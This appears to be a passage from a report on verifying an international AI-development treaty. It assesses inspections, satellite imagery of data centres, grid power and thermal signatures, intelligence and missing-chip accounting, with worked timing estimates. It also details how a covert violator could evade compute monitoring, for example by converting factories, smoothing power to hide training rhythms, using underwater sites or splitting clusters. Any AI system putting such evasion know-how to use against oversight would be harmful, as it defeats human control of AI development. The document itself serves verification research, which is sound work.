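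Andersson Sundén and colleagues, from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, recommend continuous monitoring of AI, with inspections as a backstop. They base this on a study of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral treaties, 95% of the inspectors came from the other party. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution in 47% of cases, and such institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

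The data cover what states have agreed to, but not how quickly any of these methods detected a violation. The recommendation is more convincing when the timing of a pause is considered. If a meter raised an alarm after one day and inspectors arrived two days later, they would reach the site on the third day of the run, whereas random monthly visits, each with an 80% chance of detecting the run, would take 38 days on average. The operator may have paused by the third day, but the meter would still have its record of the first. Inspectors would still need to make some visits at random, because a broken or spoofed meter raises no alarm.

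Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want anomalies in computing to trigger inspections automatically. They say states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. An automatic trigger would save the days or months that a government might spend deciding whether to accuse another.

Staffing could be the tightest limit on inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about 100 inspectors. Covering 50 data centres with teams as large as the one at Votkinsk would take 1,500 people. Guards could watch gates and seals, but the teams would also need people who understand the logs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers who work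 on frontier AI.

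## Does building or converting a data centre give warning before training starts?

Construction can reveal a hidden site's location to inspectors long before the site can train anything, because building a large data centre takes many months of outdoor work. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation.

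A day of warning before training starts is more useful than a day during the run, because no forbidden weights exist yet. Early warning matters most when the limit is low, because a large site could cross it within days.

### From bare land to the first chips

The table shows the usual order of work, with timings from three sites. The data centre company Khazna is building the Ajman site in the United Arab Emirates, and Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee.

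| Stage | Visible to satellites? | Timing at one site |
|---|---|---|
| Buying land or a building | No | Colossus 1: about four months before visible work |
| Permits | No, but some governments publish them | Varies by place |
| Clearing and foundations | Yes, clearing even in coarse images | Ajman: at least six months |
| Steel frame and roof | Yes | Ajman: roof well advanced 13 months after ground-breaking |
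| Cooling and backup generators | Yes, in sharp images | Colossus 2: chillers in place 41 days before the first cluster ran |
| Substation | Usually, unless it is indoors | Colossus 1: second one still unfinished six months after 100,000 chips were running |
| Installing chips | No, apart from vehicles outside | Colossus 1: 19 days from first rack to training |

The stages can overlap. A substation, which connects a site to the electricity grid, is a poor predictor of when training will begin, because a builder in a hurry can power the site with generators first.

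The Federation of American Scientists tracked the Ajman site in satellite images. In May 2024 the site had two fenced yards and some storage units, and nobody had announced a data centre there. On 14 October, the day before Khazna announced the project, free images with ten-metre pixels showed the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth. Khazna claimed on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August.

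Khazna first promised operation by the third quarter of 2025. It later gave December 2026 for the initial phase, 26 months after ground-breaking. Anyone relying on the first announcement would have expected the site more than a year too early. A violator would want to hide the site's purpose and might call the building a warehouse.

The early stages of construction give a long warning, but cleared land and a concrete slab could become almost anything, and equipment that points to a data centre appears much later. To estimate when a site will start operating, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The interval was shorter, at 107 days, at Huawei's site near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first structurally complete building to 24 February 2025 and the start of operation to 11 June 2025, about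 20 months after land clearing began on 8 October 2023.

### How analysts find a site and estimate its size

Epoch AI began its Frontier Data Centers project in 2025. By September 2026, the project covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Most of Epoch AI's data centre discoveries start with written leads rather than satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists company announcements, news, other databases and social media as sources. For example, after a *New York Times* report mentioned Amazon data centres in Mississippi, analysts searched satellite images of Madison County, found newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The team finds some sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft sites it came across while looking for a Meta site in Ohio.

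To distinguish an AI data centre from a factory or warehouse, analysts check a candidate site for the combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Some data centres don't fit this pattern, such as Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside.

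Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and from that the number of chips:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = computer power ÷ power per chip

The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers, and the power per chip includes its share of the server and network. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and used the model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document stated almost exactly the same capacity.

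Other estimates are less precise. The model's results ranged from 77% to 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. Analysts had already tuned the model using those figures, so this was not an independent test. The analysts expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and product specifications leave room for cooling errors of up to a factor of two. Misidentifying the cooling system can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

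Estimates of computing capacity based on power are also uncertain because they depend on the type of chip. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 1 in September 2024 imply that 100,000 H100s needed 139 MW. At that ratio, the 239 MW at Colossus 2 a year later would have supported 172,000 H100s, but the newer chips there had the computing capacity of 278,000. Someone who measured the power correctly but assumed the chips were H100s would have underestimated the computing capacity by 38%.

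Documents help analysts find sites and also reduce these errors. American data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications may include the address, the owner and building plans. Epoch AI compared six sources for the power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

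A covert builder would withhold or falsify much of this information, so Epoch AI's success with announced sites is weak evidence that it could find a hidden one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centres in ordinary satellite images without already knowing where to look, because the buildings may look too generic. It cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation accepts that images cannot show chips, but defends the use of images as an independent check on construction. Governments may be able to find more than Epoch AI, which relies on commercial images, because they have better satellites and can combine what they see with secret intelligence.

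### How often somebody looks

Low-resolution images of a site are available about every three days, according to Epoch AI, although clouds can hide the ground. They can show land clearing and new buildings. Identifying cooling equipment and counting its fans requires pixels of about 30 centimetres or less, and images that sharp are available only sporadically. A recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

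Even daily images give no warning until somebody examines them. Epoch AI lists five high-resolution images of Colossus 1, a famous site whose location it knew, for the 26 months from the start of work to June 2026, and seven of Horinger over nearly three years. Both sites average about one image every five months.

If analysts check an area only every 90 days, they could miss up to 90 days of building work. They can later use stored images to work out when construction began, but by then they have lost that warning time. Searching a whole country every week is much harder than checking one suspicious address. Software could do much of the search, but the Federation of American Scientists considers automatic detection of data centres mostly conceptual so far. The software would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings.

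### A factory that became a data centre

Musk had received estimates that a new data centre would take 18 to 24 months to build, according to NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer*. He chose an empty Electrolux appliance factory instead. The factory had 785,000 square feet (about 73,000 square metres) of floor space, according to Gresham Smith's *Designing xAI’s First Supercomputer Facility*, so xAI did not need to build the foundations, frame and roof.

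Musk says the site was running within 122 days. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips and helped to build the system, gives the same figure and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024. It estimates that the site had 25,000 H100s on 11 August, 109 days later, and 100,000 on 2 September, after 131 days. This makes 122 days plausible for the main building work, but it is only a partial check because Epoch AI's timeline relies partly on company statements.

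The project took longer than 122 days. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a Substack article that is weaker evidence than the dated images, reports that a holding company bought the factory in December 2023 without a press release, and that the public learned of the project in June 2024. If those dates are right, the news came about two months before the first chips ran. Someone watching property sales could have had eight months' notice, but only by guessing what the buyer intended.

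xAI's next claim fits the record less well. The company said it doubled the system in roughly 92 days, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* reports. Epoch AI dates the full 200,000 chips to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000.

Converting the factory still changed the outside of the site. The first mobile generators arrived about four months before the system powered up, according to Cleanview. Later images show gas turbines, backup generators, chillers, cooling towers and three substations. Analysts could see all of this equipment, but had much less time to notice it. The 109 days at Colossus 1 were more than 16 months shorter than the 612 days at Horinger.

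Other empty buildings could save a violator even more outdoor work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that a former Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, now being converted into a data centre, already has a substation. Extending an existing site can also be fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records land clearing beside an existing building at that site on 28 February 2025 and a first cluster of about 110,000 chips by roughly 19 October, 233 days later. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* says reaching 200 MW took six months, compared with around 15 months for rivals' clusters.

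All these sites are much larger than a violator may need. The 121 chillers at Colossus 2 could support 200 MW, or about 1.7 MW each. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents drawing 10 MW would need about six such chillers, which would attract little attention beside a factory.

Cryptocurrency mines could also be converted, since they already have a large electricity supply and ways to remove heat. Machines built for Bitcoin mining cannot train AI, so a violator would have to replace them, and would often need better cooling, backup power and a faster network. New chillers or generators might appear outside, but a known mine has an innocent explanation for using a lot of power. Based on the Memphis factory, two to six months is a reasonable guess for how long a conversion would take. A mine might need less electrical work than the factory but more changes to its buildings.

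### When nothing changes outside

Construction gives no warning if the chips are already running permitted inference, because the operator can switch them to forbidden training without building anything. If the chips need faster connections for training, technicians can install these indoors.

A data centre can change use with little change in its appearance, and Colossus 1 is a recent example. In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing capacity, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started by 1 June. An image from 15 June showed no major changes since February, apart from solar panels beside the facility. This was an ordinary commercial deal, but a secret switch to forbidden training would be no easier to see. The site's estimated 276,000 H100-equivalents could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 52 days at 40% utilisation.

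A violator might also put hidden AI chips into an ordinary data centre that already has power, cooling and security guards. Deliveries and perhaps some extra cooling could attract attention, but the building would still look like an ordinary data centre. If installation went as fast as at Colossus 1, training could begin within three weeks of the first rack's arrival.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

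In an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards and give three reasons for preferring this to searching for secret data centres.

Their first reason is that hidden sites may be too small to find reliably. A violator could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and could use air-cooled chips to avoid distinctive liquid cooling. When they wrote in 2024, around 500 data centres worldwide already exceeded 10 MW, so a violator would have had many places to put such clusters. They think a state would gladly pay 30% more to divide the run.

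They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. In 2024, non-AI work used more than 80% of data centres' power. Inspecting all large data centres would mean visiting many with no AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. If inspectors end up looking for chips anyway, tracking them from the start may be simpler.

Finally, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants necessary for making AI chips, far fewer than the buildings that could house the chips. Tracking chips can also reveal a problem earlier than watching for construction, if somebody notices a missing shipment before the violator has prepared a building for it.

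But tracking works badly for chips that disappeared before it began, and Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that about a million chips may be unaccounted for. Inspectors who learn that chips are missing also still don't know where to go. A search can find the location without relying on the violator's own records of purchases and transfers.

Dividing a project into smaller sites makes each one harder to find but gives searchers more chances. If each of 20 sites had an independent 5% chance of discovery before training began, the chance of finding at least one would be 64%. The risks would not be independent, because a disguise that worked at one site would probably work at the others. But one discovery could lead investigators to the other sites through shared suppliers, builders and staff.

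Baker and colleagues supplement satellite images with documents from companies that supply specialised data centre equipment, and with inspections that check declared buildings for hidden rooms. They expect underwater or otherwise hidden sites with strong security to be hard to find with these methods.

Hidden data centres may be easiest to detect during construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that underwater facilities with 100,000 H100-equivalents are technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. According to the paper, satellite images and supply-chain monitoring should together be a powerful way to detect such a site while it is being built. Finding it afterwards would be much harder, though maintenance visits might reveal it and underwater microphones could help. Builders could disguise an underground site as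 a mine or a civil engineering project. Its construction would be easier to hide than that of an underwater site, but the finished site might be easier to find.

Scher and Thiergart favour doing both, and putting more effort into chips when the other side is a determined state. A search is most useful under an agreement like the draft treaty, which bans large hidden stocks of chips even before any training starts.

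### Warning time at new, converted and existing sites

The table below shows the time from the first visible outdoor work to the first chips in operation. The next two columns show how many days of warning remain if analysts check the area every 30 or 90 days and work begins just after a check. "Measured" means that Epoch AI dated the work from images and documents, although it inferred some of the dates when operation began.

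| Site | First outdoor work to operation | Left with checks every 30 days | Left with checks every 90 days | Basis for the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New site (Horinger) | 612 days | 582 days | 522 days | Measured |
| Extended site (Colossus 2) | 233 days | 203 days | 143 days | Measured |
| Converted factory (Colossus 1) | 109 days | 79 days | 19 days | Measured |
| Converted cryptocurrency mine | 60–180 days | 30–150 days | 0–90 days | Judgment |
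| Hidden AI chips in an ordinary data centre | Possibly none | Possibly none | Possibly none | Judgment |
| Existing AI chips switched to forbidden training | None | None | None | Judgment, consistent with the change of user at Colossus 1 |

The two columns for remaining warning assume that analysts recognise the site at their first check after work begins. That is optimistic when the only sign is a cleared field or a new road beside an old factory. Analysts would have had about 107 days before operation if they recognised Horinger only once its building was complete, and about 41 days if they recognised Colossus 2 only once its chillers were in place. With checks every 90 days, the warning could shrink to 17 days at Horinger, and the first cluster at Colossus 2 could be running before the next check.

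## What can electricity use and heat reveal, and how soon?

A hidden cluster can look like a warehouse, but its chips need electricity while they run, and nearly all of that electricity becomes heat. Both the electricity use and the heat could reveal a site that nobody noticed during construction.

xAI's Colossus needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips in March 2025, as much as 250,000 households, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That is 1.5 kW per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Newer chips draw more power each but need less for the same work. Epoch AI's estimates for the first cluster at Colossus 2 imply about 2.2 kW per chip, but each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, so the load per H100-equivalent is only 0.86 kW.

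| H100-equivalents | Load with H100s | Households with the same demand | Load with newer chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 1,250 | 0.9 MW |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 12,500 | 8.6 MW |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 125,000 | 86 MW |
| 500,000 | 750 MW | 625,000 | 430 MW |

Pilz and colleagues found that computing power per watt in leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. At that rate, the electrical load of a cluster with a given computing power halves about every 2.4 years, so monitors would have to look for ever smaller loads.

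Some legitimate facilities use as much power as even the larger loads in the table. A bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, uses 700 MW, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. That is enough to run about 470,000 H100s, and a cluster of 10,000 would need only 2% of it. Smelters and steelworks with electric furnaces also use a lot of power, so a 150 MW load would not be surprising in an industrial district, though it would be in an empty valley.

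### A short run uses little energy

The total energy of a run depends on its size and the efficiency of its chips, but hardly on how many chips share the work:

energy = total FLOP ÷ FLOP per second per chip × power per chip

At 40% utilisation and 1.5 kW per H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh). The Rockdale mine uses that much in an hour and a half. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 520 GWh, roughly what the mine uses in a month.

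A run near the draft treaty's limit would therefore barely change a monthly electricity total. At a declared site that normally draws 100 MW, the run's 1 GWh would be 1.4% of the month's use, and extra cooling during a spell of hot weather could easily add that much. Monitors would be more likely to notice the sudden 15 MW draw of a new 10,000-chip cluster, but only if they had readings from where and when it started drawing power.

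| Evidence | When it becomes available | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Before the run, possibly by years | The utility shares it |
| Live meter readings | 5–15 minutes after the load begins | The meter serves few other users |
| Monthly statistics | Up to 60 days after the load begins, if published a month late | The load is large compared with the total |
| Free satellite heat images | 24 days on average, if half the passes are cloudy | The heat stands out from its surroundings |
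| Sharp heat images from satellites or aircraft | Days to weeks | Somebody already suspects the address |

The last row is a judgment, and the waits for monthly statistics and free images are worked examples. None of these times includes the time needed to recognise that the load is suspicious.

### Requests and meters

A large new user normally has to ask the utility for a connection, and the utility may need years to build the lines and substations, so the request can come long before the first chip arrives. The utility can also learn of the project before almost anyone else. NPR (2024) reported that the local and state utilities knew about xAI's plans in Memphis, while some city council members heard of them only on the day of the announcement or the night before.

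A small request is easy to overlook, though. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, June 2025) reported a queue of large users asking for 108 GW. A 15 MW cluster would be about 1/7,000 of that. The applicant could also describe the site as a factory, or avoid the queue by generating its own power.

That last option still leaves a record where the law requires filings. In March 2025 xAI sent the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) documents showing that it was considering 1.56 GW of gas turbines for its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, according to E&E News' *XAI wants to bring more gas turbines to Memphis*. The first cluster there started about seven months later. A government running a covert project could exempt it from such filings or keep them secret.

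Once the chips are running, the utility could notice the load within minutes. Utilities compare planned and actual use every 5 to 15 minutes, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Large deviations can lead to a fine or an order to cut consumption. The monitors would learn of the load as quickly only if an agreement gave them the readings.

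If only published statistics are available, the wait could be much longer. For example, if a country publishes monthly totals one month late, a load that begins on the first day of a month appears in the figures after about 60 days, a month after a 30-day run would have ended.

Readings also become less useful as they cover more users. An extra 15 MW is a 30% increase at a substation that normally supplies 50 MW, but only 0.15% in a region that uses 10 GW, where demand changes by far more than that from one hour to the next. As a precedent for energy monitoring, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to test whether the growth figures were exaggerated. But a whole economy uses far more electricity than one cluster, and Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

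### Heat seen from above

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces such as roofs, chillers and turbine exhausts. It can show that equipment inside a finished building is running, which an ordinary photograph usually cannot.

Free satellite images cover large areas but are either infrequent or coarse. The American satellite Landsat 9 returns every 16 days, while the MODIS instruments take daily images with pixels of 250 to 1,000 metres, according to *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025). Landsat's thermal resolution is around 100 metres. Spread evenly over one pixel of that size, the heat of a 15 MW cluster would amount to 1,500 watts per square metre, more than strong midday sunlight. Over a 1,000-metre MODIS pixel, it would be only 15 watts per square metre. The real contrast is weaker in both cases because cooling equipment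 releases much of the heat as warm air or vapour, which a thermal camera hardly records.

Clouds lengthen the wait for a usable thermal image. *Fast Fourier Convolutional GAN for 30 m Clear-Sky Land Surface Temperature* (2026) explains that over thick cloud a satellite measures the temperature of the cloud top, and that thin cloud can make the ground look colder than it is. If half of Landsat 9's passes are cloudy, the average wait for a clear image is 24 days. The chance of getting at least one is then about 9% during a three-day run, 72% during a 30-day run and more than 99% during a 120-day run. A clear image helps only if analysts can tell that the hot spot is not a factory.

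Sharper images exist, but their supply has been unreliable. SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images, published a 3.5-metre-resolution picture of the Rockdale mine and said it showed "near-real-time activity". The company's first satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, so the picture was probably about two years old when it appeared in December 2025. Developments Today's *A new thermal eye on global energy infrastructure* reported that a second satellite is now in orbit and that SatVu released new images from it in May 2026. SatVu advertises such images to investors who want to know when a data centre goes live. Monitors would want the same date, because it limits how much training could already have happened.

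A violator can also hide the heat. Wasil and colleagues mention building underground, pumping heat into a large body of water, and placing a data centre inside a power plant. A 15 MW cluster would use 1.5% of the output of a 1,000 MW plant, whose own heat would hide the cluster's. Satellites have tracked warm water from a Korean nuclear plant of about 5,900 MW for up to 100 kilometres, but that water enters the sea at the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* considers underwater clusters of 150 to 200 MW, whose heat would disperse at depth. SatVu's new satellite would be little help in detecting them, because it lacks the pair of infrared channels needed to measure sea temperature accurately. Satellites that have those channels produce much coarser images.

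### The turbines in Memphis

Thermal images have contradicted an official account of an AI site's power supply. xAI installed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1 without permits and in early 2025 applied to run 15 permanently. After aerial photographs showed all 35, the mayor of Memphis said only 15 were on and the others were stored on site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, then took thermal images that showed 33 giving off significant heat, according to *xAI allegedly pollutes Memphis with over 30 methane gas turbines*, a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

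The center released the images in April 2025, about eight months after the first chips at the site started running. Taking thermal images from an aircraft is quick, so most of that time passed before anyone decided to look. It took this long even though people knew the address and could see the turbines, neither of which would be true of a hidden site.

The same pattern followed across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines power Colossus 2. In January 2026 xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, said it was running 27 turbines there. Late that month journalists flew a thermal drone over the plant, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported 15 turbines running without permits. Public records showed that at least 18 had run since November, so a single image could miss equipment that was off. State regulators, who considered portable turbines exempt from permits,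 counted 69 by July. The turbines' combined capacity was 1,775 MW, according to Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

xAI had turned to turbines because the grid could not supply enough electricity in time. A violator might choose them to keep the load off the utility's meters. But gas turbines turn less than half of their fuel's energy into electricity, so the site gives off more heat than it would on grid power, and it also needs a gas supply and produces exhaust. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) detected the Southaven plant's exhaust with a NASA instrument that covers the contiguous United States every hour. The data centre was drawing nearly 1 GW at the time, about 65 times as much as 10,000 H100s, and each pixel measured 2 by 4.5 kilometres. The result does not show that the instrument could find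 a small cluster.

### Could an outsider recognise training from the grid?

The rhythm of power use when thousands of chips work in step might distinguish training from other computing, whereas heat and total load do not. Choukse and colleagues recorded this rhythm on racks of H100s during a large training job and found most of the fluctuation at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. They write that power can fall close to its idle level each time the chips pause, and that the largest jobs can make demand swing by tens or hundreds of megawatts.

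Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads*, describe such a load as a square wave. If demand jumps up and down by 2P in total and spends a share D of each cycle at the higher level, the part of the signal at h times the basic frequency has an amplitude of

4P ÷ (hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

If the load of 100,000 H100s alternates between 75 and 150 MW, spending equal time at each level, P is 37.5 MW and D is one half. The amplitude is then 48 MW at the basic frequency, zero at twice that frequency and 16 MW at three times.

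Nvidia warns that swings of this size can raise or lower the voltage for other customers on the grid. Grid operators have methods for tracing an oscillation to its source. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation with swings of about 200 MW, which stopped only when the operators took the unit out of service. In principle, monitors could measure voltage at ordinary sockets, perhaps even in a neighbouring country on the same grid, and trace the swings to a hidden cluster. If that worked, they might need only minutes or hours to recognise a signal that repeats every second or so.

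None of these papers demonstrates detecting a hidden training run from its electricity use. Choukse and colleagues measured power inside data centres, while Krajacic and colleagues simulated grids and assumed the data centres' locations were known. Grid reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations near one cycle per second, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), but measurements from the newest sites were not public when that paper was published.

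Distance would also make the signal hard to interpret. A grid amplifies swings close to its own natural frequencies, so a strong oscillation need not come from a large cluster. The effects of two data centres can also partly cancel. Krajacic and colleagues name particle accelerators, arc furnaces and smelters as older sources of pulsing loads. 10,000 H100s swinging between half and full power would change demand by 7.5 MW, a small fraction of the Florida disturbance.

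Operators have good commercial reasons to remove the rhythm anyway, because it can damage generators and destabilise the grid. Choukse and colleagues built software that fills the pauses with useless calculations, slowing training by less than 5%. Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their power use above a chosen floor. In a simulation, setting the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Batteries in the racks can smooth the load without deliberately wasting energy. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from a large working cluster. The power supply proposed in *EasyRider* (2026) turns a sudden 80% drop in a rack's power into a gradual change on the grid over tens of seconds.

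These measures cost far less than the disguises researchers tried against sensors on single chips, which slowed training by 28 to 69%. They would not look suspicious either, since honest operators also have reasons to use them. Methods that detect training from the power a site draws from the grid may therefore stop working for new data centres before anyone has tested them.

### Finding an unexplained load

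Smoothing does not change the average load. A battery can cover a pause of a few seconds, but supplying 15 MW for a day would take 360 megawatt-hours, and the battery would then have to recharge. Monitors can therefore still check whether an area uses more electricity than its known consumers should. They need to estimate what those consumers normally draw, and any unexplained use has to exceed the error in that estimate. For a 10 GW region, a 1% error is 100 MW, enough to hide six clusters of 10,000 H100s each.

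A violator can avoid adding unexplained electricity use by training at a site whose large load is already accepted. A bitcoin mine could switch off 15 MW of mining machines and run 10,000 H100s on the same supply. The operator of a data centre full of AI chips could replace permitted inference with training and keep total electricity use almost unchanged.

Energy data are most useful for finding undeclared sites. They can reveal a site's address, its rough size and perhaps the date its equipment started running, but only inspectors or sensors inside can establish whether the site is using the power for training. The draft treaty bans large unmonitored stocks of chips, so locating a site may be enough even without proof of training.

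## How quickly would intelligence alone find a hidden project?

Without permission, a state can watch a rival country by satellite, recruit informants there, intercept messages, follow money and specialists, and count missing chips. Monitors have only these methods if an agreement provides no inspectors, sensors or chip reports, or if a violator keeps a project away from all of them.

The speed at which intelligence agencies would find a hidden project is hard to estimate because they rarely publish their successes and never learn of some failures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, including a group for finding covert projects, but orders them by an informal judgment of cost and effectiveness rather than by speed. The available evidence consists of a few old weapons programmes, estimates of missing chips,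 and expert judgment.

### People, messages and money

An informant can reveal a project at any stage and explain its purpose. A builder might talk before the chips arrive, an engineer might report the training in its first week, and a defector might describe it years later. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reward and protect researchers who report secret projects, and Koopmanschap and Barten also recommend whistleblower programmes. But an insider in a closed state needs a safe way to make contact. Analysts also need time to check the story, because a rival can send false informants.

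*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important. It predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap but also flood analysts with disinformation and noise. AI may also make spying in person more dangerous, because software for predicting crime could help a counterintelligence service guess where a foreign officer will operate.

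Intercepted messages can give warning before training, while the violator is hiring staff and ordering equipment, or during training, when engineers discuss faults. A team that works in one building and keeps its computers offline leaves little to intercept. If the violator spreads the run over many sites, the sites have to exchange data throughout training.

Any warning from financial records would mostly come before training starts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects a covert project to leave a substantial money trail and suggests looking at purchases of chips, raw materials and data centre components. A government can hide such purchases more easily than a company can. Ten thousand H100-equivalents cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, a small fraction of the roughly $100 billion the United States spends on intelligence each year. The trail is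 easier to follow when the buyer needs foreign banks or sellers. Public sources can also help. Baker and colleagues mention social media posts and news reports that reveal hidden construction.

Specialists who change jobs or stop publishing can reveal a project before or during training. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. For AI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier development or to the design and manufacture of chips. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. If a tenth of them changed jobs each year, analysts would have to explain about ten moves a week, and almost all of these would have nothing to do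 with a hidden project.

Sometimes the first public sign of a training run is the release of the finished model. In 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said that Moonshot had trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The chips were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. No agreement banned the training, and American agencies may have known about it earlier. But the public accusation came after the run had ended and did not establish which country the chips were in. A violator that kept its model secret would not reveal the run through a release.

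Leaks can reveal a planned run before the developer has the chips to start it. Transformer also reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. Foreign analysts could learn from these remarks roughly how large a run DeepSeek wanted.

### Counting the missing chips

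A few companies make nearly all AI chips, so analysts can compare the number made with the number they can locate. A gap can give warning long before training starts, but it does not show whether anyone is using the missing chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced so far to the companies that own them. They think analysts could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Any such cluster would probably be much smaller, because many of the missing chips presumably belong to ordinary owners whom nobody has asked.

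Chip accounting also has to be very precise. A 1% error in a count of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000 chips, enough to hide 20 clusters of 10,000 each.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, assumes a much more thorough search. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They find most chips in large data centres and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The project bases its figure for the share of chips located, 98.5%, on this search.

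The project's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal, while the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. The range is an 80% confidence interval, so the supplement puts the chance that the true figure lies outside it at one in five. The range is a share of the world's computing power, whereas Astral Codex Ten applies the remaining 1.5% to each country's own chips.

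In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the interval corresponds to 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The median is about 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance that somebody discovers the project later. One branch of the scenario follows a hidden project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents.

MIRI's researchers are more optimistic about how many chips a search would find. One of them guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the draft treaty, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. The table shows how long each hidden stock would take to complete a large run if it worked as a single cluster at 40% utilisation.

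| Estimate | Hidden H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, low end | 10,000 | 4 years |
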